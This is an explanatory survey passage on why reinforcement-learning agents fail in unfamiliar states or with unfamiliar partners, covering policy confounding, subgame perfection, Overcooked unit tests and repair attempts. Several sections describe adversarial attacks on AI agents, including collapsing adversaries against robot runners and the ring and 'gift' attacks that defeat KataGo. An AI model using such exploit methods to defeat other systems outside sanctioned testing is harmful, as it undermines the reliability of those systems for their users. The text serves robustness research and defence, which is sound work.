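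The clearest measurements of how agents cope with unfamiliar states come from tasks with no partner. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained agents to control simulated robots that walk or hop. They then had each agent take over from states in the middle of an independently trained agent's most successful runs. The agent that took over failed if the robot fell. The table gives failure rates for agents trained with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards some randomness in the policy.

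| Robot | PPO, continuing its own runs | PPO, taking over from another PPO agent | SAC, continuing its own runs | SAC, taking over from another SAC agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

These failures can't result from clashing conventions, because each task has only one player. The states were also manageable, since the agents that produced them almost always kept going without falling. Lan and colleagues plotted the states that six Humanoid agents visited and found almost no overlap, even between agents trained with the same algorithm. Each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a particular posture, so an agent that took over from another had to change the posture without falling.

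The Ant has four legs and is hard to knock over, which probably explains its low failure rates. An agent can take some poor actions in unfamiliar states without failing if it has time to recover.

The SAC agents' value estimates partly predicted failure. When a Humanoid agent took over from another SAC agent, its value estimates averaged 103 in states where it went on to fall, 305 in states where it stayed up, and 590 in states from its own runs. The DQN's estimates in Amidar predicted failure less well because they were consistently too high in altered states.

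### Shortcuts that work only on the usual route

Sometimes an agent fails when it is away from its usual route because training has taught it to ignore information it needs there. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call the cause policy confounding. An agent's policy determines which states it sees, which creates correlations between features of those states. The network can then rely on a correlation that would disappear if the agent behaved differently.

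Their main example is a maze called Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, and has to walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It gains 1 point for the right goal, loses 1 for the wrong one and loses 0.1 per timestep. The agent has a memory of past observations. A trained agent might go up after a green signal and down after a purple one, taking a separate path to each goal. Its position on the path then reveals the colour, so it no longer needs to remember the signal.

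The researchers trained agents with PPO, then tested them with a patch of ice in the middle of the maze that moved them from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. The agents could no longer choose the right goal, although they had seen the signal and could still reach either goal.

In symbols, let $\Phi(s)$ be the features of the state that the network uses. The policy $\pi$ confounds these features if, for some state and action,

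$$R^\pi(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of the next state. The left side is the reward for action $a$ in states with those features that the policy actually visits. The "do" on the right means setting the features directly and considering every state that has them, visited or not. In the maze, being at the green goal always earns 1 point under the trained policy. If someone places the agent there, it earns 1 or loses 1, depending on the signal.

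The timing supports this explanation. Scores in the icy maze at first rose along with scores in the ordinary maze, then began to fall when the agents committed to one path for each colour. Suau and colleagues suggest that the network may forget that a feature mattered under earlier policies once almost all of its training data comes from the current policy. Agents can lose good behaviour in unusual states this way even if they visited those states early in training.

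The researchers also varied the breadth of the training data. A DQN learns from a buffer of stored experience, much of it produced by older versions of its policy. With 100,000 stored timesteps, the DQN handled the ice perfectly, but with only 10,000, its score in the icy maze fell late in training. Replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the drop in this maze, although this wasn't enough in Key2Door. Stored experience doesn't always prevent the problem. Witty and colleagues' DQN also learned from a buffer, but none of its earlier policies could have produced a game that began with a segment already filled in.

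A third task, Diversion, shows that the problem doesn't depend on memory. The agent sees exactly where it is in a grid of two rows. Its best route stays in the top row, so during training it can ignore the part of its input that indicates its row. When a barrier forces it into the bottom row, it gets lost.

Something similar may explain why Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents ignored the bottom pot in Asymmetric Advantages. In self-play, that pot would always have been empty, so a network could disregard its contents without losing points. Nobody has checked whether those networks did disregard them.

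Suau later found that a detail of the learning algorithm affects how readily an agent picks up these shortcuts. Instead of $Q(s, a)$, most policy gradient methods use the advantage

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the average return from the state. This measures how much better an action is than expected. If the network's estimate of $V$ ignores a feature, the advantage is small for common combinations of state and action, and large for rare ones. In Key2Door, take an agent that ignores whether it has the key. When it chooses the best action nine times in ten, trying the door with the key has an advantage of only 0.006, while trying it without the key has an advantage of −0.994. The rare failure therefore counts about 166 times as much as the common success.

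Subtracting $V$ doesn't change the expected gradient, but it does change the estimate from a batch of ordinary size. PPO agents trained with advantages did well in the altered versions of all three tasks, while agents trained with raw $Q$ values did badly. Most implementations of PPO rescale the advantages within each batch, which removed the benefit in Suau's experiments. Suau suspects this is why PPO did so badly in the earlier paper. All three tasks are tiny and were built to expose the problem, so the size of the effect in Overcooked is unknown. Changing how samples are weighted also can't help with states that never appear in a batch.

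*ViSA* (2026) addresses the same problem in agents that learn to reach goals. It tries to prevent overfitting to the states an agent has visited by generating extra states that are reachable but rarely come up in the agent's own play.

Language models that write out their reasoning can also go wrong when the text departs from what they would usually write. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) tested 15 open-weight models on questions they could already answer, cutting off each model's reasoning at various points and inserting the beginning of its reasoning about a different question. On mathematics questions that every model had solved in all eight attempts, average accuracy fell from 100% to 74.9%. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the models on ordinary mathematics tests, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time.

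All of these models had learned to reason without interruptions, so a lack of practice with interruptions can't explain such large differences between them. Some must have learned to check and backtrack in a way that also works on unfamiliar text. Li and Goyal found that reinforcement learning could improve recovery substantially after further imitation training had stopped helping. Training an agent on its own trajectories therefore doesn't always make it fragile. The outcome also depends on whether those trajectories include mistakes and recoveries.

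### Good play off the equilibrium path

Game theory has a precise way to describe a policy that scores perfectly in self-play and fails everywhere else. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Consider a small game between two chefs who share their points:

```
Alice
├── keeps to the routine: 10 points
└── leaves a plate on the counter
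    └── Bob
        ├── carries on cooking: 8 points
        └── stands still: 0 points
```

Suppose Alice keeps to the routine, and Bob's policy is to stand still if she ever leaves a plate. This is a Nash equilibrium because Alice would lose 10 points by leaving a plate, and Bob gains nothing by changing his response to something that never happens. The pair scores 10, the highest possible score. Standing still is an absurd response to a plate, but the equilibrium condition doesn't rule it out, because Alice never leaves one.

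Subgame perfection is a stricter condition that requires the policies to form an equilibrium from every point in the game, including points that normal play never reaches. Once a plate is on the counter, Bob scores 8 if he keeps cooking and 0 if he doesn't, so subgame perfection requires him to keep cooking. Both versions of Bob score 10 with the usual Alice, but with a new partner who leaves a plate on the counter, the Bob who keeps cooking scores 8 and the other scores 0.

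The gradient explains why self-play may not find the better Bob. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that Alice leaves a plate and $q$ the probability that Bob then carries on cooking. Then

$$J = 10(1 - \varepsilon) + 8\varepsilon q, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 8\varepsilon, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \varepsilon} = 8q - 10$$

The training pressure on Bob to respond well to a plate is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so it vanishes as Alice stops leaving plates. Training always makes Alice leave fewer plates, because the derivative $8q - 10$ is negative for every possible $q$. The derivative is −10 if Bob always stands still and −2 if he always carries on, so he loses chances to practise fastest when he responds worst.

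*A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Kujur, 2026) derives a similar relationship for two-player zero-sum games. The reach probability of a decision is the product of the probabilities of the actions that lead to it. If a player has only one free choice left, the benefit guaranteed by the paper's bound is proportional to that choice's reach probability, so a choice that play never reaches gives the player no protection.

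Both conditions can be written in terms of the loss $L$, the shortfall from the best response. Let $\delta_s$ be a starting-state distribution that always begins in state $s$. A self-play policy is a Nash equilibrium from the standard start if neither chef can improve on it alone:

$$L(\pi, \pi; \rho_0) = 0$$

It is subgame perfect if the same holds from every state:

$$L(\pi, \pi; \delta_s) = 0 \quad \text{for every state } s$$

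Even this doesn't guarantee a good score. In Forced Coordination, if one chef never passes anything and the other never picks anything up, neither can earn a point by changing its own behavior alone. Their loss is therefore zero in any state where a delivery would need both of them, even though they could deliver soups if both changed.

Subgame perfection also assumes that the partner stays the same. In the game with ten identical levers, two copies of an agent that always pull the third lever play a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but each scores nothing with an unfamiliar partner who pulls the seventh.

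## Whether competition already covers unusual states

In the game with the plate, Alice stops leaving plates because she loses points for each one, so Bob gets no practice with them. If Alice gained whatever Bob lost, she would have a reason to keep leaving plates until he learned to handle them. A competitive game might therefore produce the unusual states that a cooperative game leaves out.

In the TalkRL interview, Shah argues that competition in self-play effectively makes agents explore the full space of strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an agent in self-play is trying to beat its own copy. If its strategy has a flaw, gradient descent pushes the copy towards exploiting that flaw, and the agent then has to repair it. When the players share a payoff, two copies that already earn the maximum can't raise it any further, even if either would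 play badly with a different partner.

A zero-sum version of the plate game shows how the pressure works. Suppose the routine is worth 0 to both players. If Alice leaves a plate, Bob gains 2 points by carrying on and loses 10 by standing still, and Alice's score is the negative of his. With $\varepsilon$ and $q$ as before, Bob's expected score is

$$J = \varepsilon\,[2q - 10(1 - q)] = \varepsilon\,(12q - 10)$$

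Alice's score is $-J$, which rises with $\varepsilon$ as long as $q$ is below 5/6. She therefore leaves more plates while Bob responds badly, which gives him more practice. Once $q$ passes 5/6, leaving plates lowers her score, so she stops. Bob may continue to stand still almost one time in six, because competition corrects a flaw only while exploiting it raises the opponent's score.

### The minimax guarantee

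Let $J(\pi, \mu)$ be the agent's expected score against an opponent who follows policy $\mu$ and scores $-J(\pi, \mu)$. The mathematician John von Neumann proved that in finite zero-sum games

$$\max_\pi \min_\mu J(\pi, \mu) = \min_\mu \max_\pi J(\pi, \mu) = v$$

The number $v$ is the value of the game. A policy that achieves the maximum on the left is a minimax policy, and it averages at least $v$ against every opponent, even one that behaves strangely. In rock-paper-scissors, $v$ is 0 and the minimax policy picks each move with probability 1/3.

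Clashing conventions can't hurt such an agent. Suppose two training runs each find an exact equilibrium. The agent from one run scores at least $v$ against any opponent, and the opponent from the other run holds any agent to at most $v$. When they meet, the agent scores exactly $v$, so there is no cross-play gap, unlike in the lever game.

The guarantee is weaker than a best response. Against someone who always plays rock, the minimax policy averages 0, while always playing paper earns 1. What the guarantee rules out is a score below $v$, and the worst such shortfall is the agent's exploitability:

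$$E(\pi) = v - \min_\mu J(\pi, \mu)$$

In a large game, nobody can compute this minimum, but a researcher can freeze the agent and train an opponent to beat it. If the opponent holds the agent to less than $v$, the agent is exploitable by at least the difference.

### Why self-play can miss a flaw

The guarantee applies to exact minimax policies, and a neural network trained on a finite sample of games may not be close to one. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, but in practice training can cycle through policies that each beat the one before, as in rock, paper, scissors. It can also settle in a local equilibrium, where no small change to either player's policy helps that player but a very different policy would win easily.

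Alice also has to try an exploit before she can learn that it works. Suppose her network sets the probability of leaving a plate through an adjustable number $z$, with $\varepsilon = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The gradient of her score is then

$$\frac{\partial(-J)}{\partial z} = \varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)(10 - 12q)$$

If Bob always stands still but Alice leaves a plate only once in a million games, the gradient is about 0.00001. A flaw that takes thirty unusual moves to exploit is far harder to find.

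A copy may also share the agent's errors. Suppose the network rates a position as a 99% win for one side when the other side can force a win. The side rated as losing runs the same network, so it is unlikely to try the winning moves. The game then ends as the network predicted, and training reinforces the wrong estimate. Random variation in play could correct the estimate, but only if it produced the right sequence of moves often enough.

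### Opponents that win by falling over

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested self-play agents in simulated sports between two robots, most of them humanoid. Each agent observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. Other researchers had trained these agents for 680 million to 1.36 billion timesteps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. This should make them harder to surprise than agents trained only against the latest version.

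Gleave and colleagues froze one agent, the victim, and used PPO to train an adversary that earned a reward only for beating it. The adversary could observe the victim's actions but not its weights. It trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many as the victim.

In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker wins 47% of the time, while the adversarial one wins 86% of the time without ever standing up. It collapses into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner falls over without being touched. In a penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper doesn't stand up either.

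In sumo wrestling, the adversary can't use this trick because a wrestler who falls loses. It learned instead to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of matches, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches against two others, less often than normal opponents did.

To find out why the runner fell, the researchers hid the blocker's real position from it. This masked runner always saw the blocker in a typical starting position. The table shows how often the blocker won.

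| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner's view is masked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | about 1% |

Hiding the blocker's position from the runner hurts the runner against a normal blocker but almost guarantees that it wins against the adversary. The runner therefore lost to the adversary because seeing the blocker's body made its network output bad actions. It could still run well, and the collapsed blocker was not physically in its way.

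Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result. Gleave and colleagues also tested opponents that moved at random and opponents that didn't move at all. These won less than 1% of the time in sumo and the blocking game. In the shoot-out they won as much as 30% to 50% of the time, so some kickers were fragile even without an adversary. Gleave and colleagues then modelled the usual activity inside the victims' networks during normal games. The adversaries produced the least typical activity, but the activity produced by random opponents was only slightly more typical. A network can therefore act well even when its inputs are far from its training data, and the adversary's training searched for the unusual states in which the network acts badly.

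The attack worked less well in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues think this is because the adversary controls fewer of the victim's inputs there, 15 numbers instead of 24 for the humanoids. But four-legged robots are also harder to knock over, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

The obvious defence is to train the victim against its adversary. In the blocking game, this cut the adversary's win rate from about 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against normal blockers. A runner trained against both kept most of that ability, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original had. The new adversaries tripped the runner by lying in its way, which is a more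 ordinary way to block. The researchers took this as a sign that repeated retraining might eventually remove attacks that rely on confusing the victim.

### The attack on KataGo

These robots played worse than people would, so better agents might not have such flaws. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to control more of it than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

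KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning. Before each move, a tree search explores possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. The network is trained through self-play to imitate the search's choices and predict who wins. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days and was competitive with top professionals even without search.

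The adversary played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While searching, it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random weights against weak early versions of KataGo, and moved on to a stronger version or a deeper search whenever it won often enough. Because KataGo stayed fixed at each stage, the adversary could keep working on the same weakness, which a copy in self-play can't do.

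The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after only 20.4 GPU-days of training. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

Repeating the attack on the repaired program produced a different adversary. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the group and captures it. Training this adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, 14% of what KataGo's own training took. It also beat the original program, which lacked the passing rule.

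| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and at 10 million visits it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rates come from only 50 games each, but extra search clearly didn't remove the weakness.

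The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. This is consistent with a misjudgement that both copies of KataGo would share in self-play.

A player can exploit the weakness without repeating the adversary's exact moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people used the method to beat several other programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

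### Attempts to repair Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by changing the starting-state distribution so that about one self-play game in 1,250 began from a hand-written position in which the ring attack was already under way. KataGo then played both sides as usual. Later additions raised the share of such games to a few tenths of a percent.

This stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 searching with 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for about 1,155 more GPU-days, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

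In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks from this training run and two other defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the new KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. For the second defence, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They did this because KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups.

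Each defence was then the target of newly trained adversaries:

| Defence | New adversary's method | Visits by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, December 2023 network | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
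| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the arms race almost stopped winning once the program searched more deeply, whereas the original attack had still worked well against deeper searches. But every defended program still lost to some adversary trained with less compute. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves this rule forbids.

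Most of the successful attacks used new versions of the ring. One used a longer and larger ring, while others changed the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say people find these versions about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle the versions it had practised but did not learn the general idea, which beginners grasp quickly.

The vision transformer's losses show that convolutional networks aren't the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may give an agent little reason to explore. They didn't test this by training a Go program without self-play. They suggest trying methods that train against a population of strategies or aim more directly at an equilibrium. They also suggest finding attacks with less computation. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training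 the defenders.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a less compute-intensive way to look for failures. It searches for varied game settings in which a fixed agent does badly, without training an adversary. This could help find more positions to train on, but finding failures is only part of a defence.

*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the Go champion Ke Jie told a livestream audience in August 2026 that a person can beat the top programs by pretending to be hopeless. He described messy play that draws the program along until it collapses, and said that people could win this way even after giving it nine stones. His remark was not a test, but it matches the earlier experiments.

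A more publicised match a month earlier is poor evidence either way. 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a series against KataGo and then won two. In the second game Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and won by only 4.5. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) attributes that win to a safe opening and careful defence of the lead. Shin needed a head start to win by ordinary good play, whereas people using the ring attack have won even after giving KataGo a head start.

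### A failure of state robustness

By Knott and colleagues' criterion, the Go failures are failures of state robustness, even though the researchers in all these experiments changed the opponent and kept the standard start, as they would to test partner robustness. A player should save a ring in danger whoever the opponent is. A weak opponent might miss the capture, but leaving the ring undefended would still be a mistake.

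The rules of Go support the same conclusion. Neither player has hidden information, so with perfect play every position is a win for one side, or a draw if the rules allow one. If a program loses from a winning position, it must have made at least one move that lost the forced win. It could have avoided that move without knowing anything about its opponent's habits.

Wang and colleagues also found signs of the problem inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The network processed them similarly until a late layer, where a few channels responded very differently. Training on seeded positions changed the same channels. This is only one detailed comparison, but it suggests this training altered how KataGo evaluates rings.

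The repair is the strongest evidence. KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary after playing its own copy from positions that the copy would rarely have produced, without needing to practise against an odd opponent. It improved by seeing more states, like Bob in the Button Game. The later attacks succeeded because there were many kinds of ring, and the seeded positions covered too few of them.

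In the simulated sports, the masking test supports the same conclusion for the blocker that collapses, since the runner wins if it ignores what it sees and just runs. The blockers that trip the runner are harder to classify. A runner should avoid a body in its path no matter whose it is, but the best way around it may depend on how that opponent will move next.

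## Testing an agent for each failure

Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness by training an opponent to look for it. That kind of search reveals little in Overcooked, where a hostile partner can simply block the serving area. Knott and colleagues therefore looked for failures by hand, using unit tests, a method from software engineering. In software, a unit test runs part of a program on an awkward input and checks the output. A unit test for an Overcooked agent puts it in an awkward position and checks what it does next.

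### What an average score hides

Researchers usually judge an agent by its average reward over many games, and a rare failure barely changes that average. Suppose an agent freezes in one game out of 500 and loses 100 points when it does. Its average falls by 0.2 points, which is too little to notice. If people play a million games with the agent, it will freeze in about 2,000.

Studies with human players are usually too small to reveal such failures. Carroll and colleagues' 60 participants played about 300 games, and a situation that comes up once in 1,000 games has only a 26% chance of appearing in that many. Knott and colleagues tried testing with people first, but the players differed so much that they would have needed a huge sample to get a clear result. Even with a larger sample, games recorded before an agent's release may not resemble the games that follow, because people change how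 they play once they get used to the agent.

An average score can also hide which partner earned the points. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that try to adapt to a partner using a record of earlier play, without changing their weights. When paired with the most self-sufficient kind of scripted chef, these agents averaged 40 points in four of the six kitchens they had trained in. An agent that moved at random averaged between 35 and 40 in those four kitchens, so the chef was earning nearly all the points alone.

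*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly by counting useful hand-overs, in which one chef puts down an object, the other picks it up, and it ends up in a delivered soup. The study paired people with four kinds of agent, all trained with populations of varied partners. In Forced Coordination, where the chefs have to pass things across, the correlation between the team's score and the number of useful hand-overs was 0.81. In Counter Circuit, where each chef can cook alone, it was only 0.19, and the agents ignored 70% to 98% of the hand-overs that people started.

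Ignoring an onion on the counter isn't always a mistake, since two chefs can do well by cooking separately. But these agents also did badly when they had to accept help. When a scripted chef in Counter Circuit only put onions on the counter for them, two of the four agents scored zero and the other two averaged about two soups. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about teams of language models, which can pass a task because one member did another's job.

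### How to write a test

Knott and colleagues first list unusual situations. The states include a finished soup that nobody has delivered, crowded counters, and an agent holding something useless. The partners include an expert, a beginner, someone who likes to deliver the soups, and someone who has stopped playing for a while.

The next step is to turn each situation into one or two concrete positions in which a person with time to think would see exactly what the agent should do. The position, the right response and a time limit make up the test. Ten tests came out of this:

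| What it tests | Situation | The agent passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| States | A finished soup is on a counter | Picks it up and delivers it |
| States | A dish or onion the agent needs is on a counter | Picks it up |
| States | The agent is holding the wrong object | Puts it on a counter |
| States | The agent is standing somewhere unlikely | Carries on as normal |
| States | The counters hold an unusual number of objects | Carries on as normal |
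| Partners | The partner is blocking a dispenser the agent needs | Takes the object from a counter instead |
| Partners | Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Puts its own down |
| Partners | The agent is in the partner's way | Moves aside |
| Partners, with memory | The partner stands still | Takes over the partner's tasks |
| Partners, with memory | The partner moves at random | Takes over the partner's tasks |

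Knott and colleagues gave their agents recurrent networks, which carry information from one timestep to the next, so the agents could in principle pass the last two tests by recognising the partner.

Each test has several variants, with the chefs and the objects on the counters in slightly different places, because a trained network may pass with a dish on one counter and fail with it on the next. An ordinary program usually needs only one or two tests per situation. The researchers ran 50 rollouts per test, each a short stretch of play from the test position, and recorded the share that succeeded. Fifty rollouts are enough to find common failures but not rare ones. An agent that passes all 50 could still have a failure rate of almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

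Finally, the researchers watched trained agents play and joined in, steering the game into odd positions and behaving in ways people rarely do. When an agent failed in a new way, they added a test for it.

### Checking that the tests are fair

A low score would mean little if sensible players also failed the tests, so Knott and colleagues ran them on a hand-written planner. At each timestep, the planner lists the tasks that need doing, such as putting an onion in the pot, then chooses one and works out a path. Adjustable settings control how far ahead it looks, how often it pauses, whether it takes its partner into account and whether it gives way in a collision. With its most capable settings, it passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the partner tests that need memory.

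The last figure is a problem for the tests because the planner has no memory, apart from a rule that makes it move at random when it has been stuck for a while. A chef that always does the most urgent task will often take over from an absent partner without detecting the absence, so passing a memory test doesn't show that an agent has recognised its partner.

The researchers also tested the clones of human players they had used as training partners, and versions of the planner with settings fitted to human games. The scores below are averages over four kitchens.

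| Player | State tests | Partner tests | Partner tests with memory | Average game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human clone | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Planner fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

The two players' game scores differ by only 6 points, but their results on the state tests differ by 60 percentage points. The fitted planner pauses in about 60% of timesteps to imitate human slowness, which probably lowers its game score without making its decisions worse. The clone scores low for other reasons, including that it often handles unusual positions badly. A designer who saw only the game scores would think the two players were about equally good.

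### Varied starts and varied partners

Knott and colleagues then used the tests to compare ways of training an agent. They had developed the method on Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, so they designed four new ones to avoid fitting the tests to familiar layouts. Bottleneck has a narrow corridor that fits one chef at a time. Room is a large open space. In Center Objects, the fastest route for carrying things runs through a central gap that usually fits one chef. In Center Pots, the pots stand in the middle and the chefs have to walk around them.

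The researchers started with Carroll and colleagues' method of training an agent with PPO alongside one human clone. Players recruited online supplied about 30 games per kitchen for making the clones. The researchers then varied the method in three ways: replacing the clone with a planner, choosing a partner at random from a population for each episode, or starting each training episode from a state recorded in a game between two people, which they called "diverse starts".

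The researchers evaluated every agent on the unit tests and in ordinary games with 20 partners it had not encountered in training. Ten of these partners were clones made from a separate half of the human data, and ten were planners with different settings. The validation reward is the average score in these games. The researchers trained five agents for each set-up, each with a different random seed.

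No trained agent scored above 65% on the tests. The table summarises how each change affected the results, averaged over the four kitchens.

| Change in training | Unit tests | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse starts | Higher in almost every comparison | Level or lower |
| 20 clones instead of one | Higher | Higher |
| 20 planners instead of one | Mostly level or lower | Mostly level or lower |
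| One planner instead of one clone | Higher for states, otherwise level or lower | About level |
| Ten clones and ten planners instead of 20 clones | About level | Higher |

Training from diverse starts raised scores on the partner tests as well as the state tests, although it gave the agent no new partners. The partner tests also begin from preset positions, and many agents may have been failing them because those positions were unfamiliar. The one clear exception was in Center Pots, where agents that trained with a planner did worse on the partner tests when they also had diverse starts.

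The fall in validation reward is harder to explain. Knott and colleagues compare it to the way image classifiers often lose some accuracy on ordinary images when they are trained to resist deliberately misleading ones. Their full paper reports the fall for agents that trained with planners, but their shorter conference version reports it for agents that trained with a population of 20.

Such a loss is worth accepting only if odd positions come up often enough. Suppose diverse starts lower the score by 5 points in an ordinary game and raise it by 60 in a game with an odd position. They then raise the average score if more than one game in 13 contains an odd position. Before running the experiment, the researchers also worried that games between two people might contain the wrong odd positions, because a person playing with an agent may reach different states.

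The results for populations surprised the researchers. They suspect that the planners were too varied for the agent to learn to play with all of them, whereas the clones differed only in their random training seed. To investigate, they trained a separate agent with each of the 20 planners in Counter Circuit, and the agents' scores varied widely. This is weak support for their explanation, because it may only show that some planners are bad training partners, which would lower the score of an agent trained with the whole population even if variety did no harm.

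Planners with randomly chosen settings made better training partners than planners the researchers had picked to be as different as possible, which fits the researchers' explanation. But enlarging the planner population to as many as 500 slowly raised every score, which fits it less well. Knott and colleagues think a larger network and longer training might solve the problem.

Some of the average results also don't hold in every kitchen. The mixed population's higher validation reward came entirely from Bottleneck, and may be partly because the validation partners were also a mixture of clones and planners. The comparison between planners reversed in Bottleneck, where the hand-picked ones did much better on validation reward and the memory tests. With diverse starts, training with a single planner gave slightly better results on the state tests than training with a single clone in Room and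 Center Objects, but worse results in Bottleneck.

Knott and colleagues call their conclusions about particular training methods preliminary. They are more confident that the tests reveal things that validation reward does not. Diverse starts had opposite effects on the two measures, which is good evidence for this.

### The same tests in other kitchens

In a master's thesis, Ruhdorfer adapted the tests to Asymmetric Advantages and to Many Orders, a tight kitchen with several possible soups. The new suite has 15 tests in 112 variants. The table compares self-play agents with the best result for any agent trained with a population of partners. The best results in the same row may come from different agents.

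| Kitchen and agent | State tests | Partner tests | Partner tests with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages, self-play | 27% | 35% | 34% |
| Asymmetric Advantages, best with a population | 61% | 81% | 84% |
| Many Orders, random moves | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| Many Orders, self-play | 11% | 57% | 40% |
| Many Orders, best with a population | 53% | 84% | 74% |

Some agents now passed well over 65% of the partner tests, although the tests and kitchens differ from the original ones. The state tests remained the hardest in both kitchens. Agents that practice with many partners still seem to handle some unusual states poorly, even though the practice exposes them to some.

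In Many Orders, a chef that moves at random will often pass the partner tests because it gets out of its partner's way by accident. The self-play agents' 57% is hardly better than the random agent's score. Anyone who writes such tests should first run a random agent on them to see what score chance alone produces.

Ruhdorfer also paired the agents with a scripted chef that only puts onions in pots. In Asymmetric Advantages, the ordinary self-play agent averaged 169 points when this chef worked in one position and 0.6 when it worked in the other. Averaging the two scores would suggest mediocre performance and hide the almost total failure in the second position.

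### A four-cell test

Unit tests show which situations an agent fails in. To choose a remedy, it also helps to know whether unfamiliar partners, unusual states or both cause the failures. A simple experiment is to have the agent play full games under all four combinations of familiar or unfamiliar partner and usual or unusual starting state.

The familiar partner for an agent trained by self-play is its own copy, but for an agent trained with a population it should be a member of that population. One of Ruhdorfer's population-trained agents scored 0 with its copy in Many Orders but averaged 185 with other agents, so using the copy as its familiar partner would have been badly misleading.

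The unfamiliar partner should require the agent to play differently. If the same policy is best with every partner, changing the partner can't reveal a lack of partner robustness. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) therefore requires that the agent's best policy in its Overcooked experiments depend on hidden characteristics of the partner.

To make the four cells comparable, divide each score by the best response's score in the same cell:

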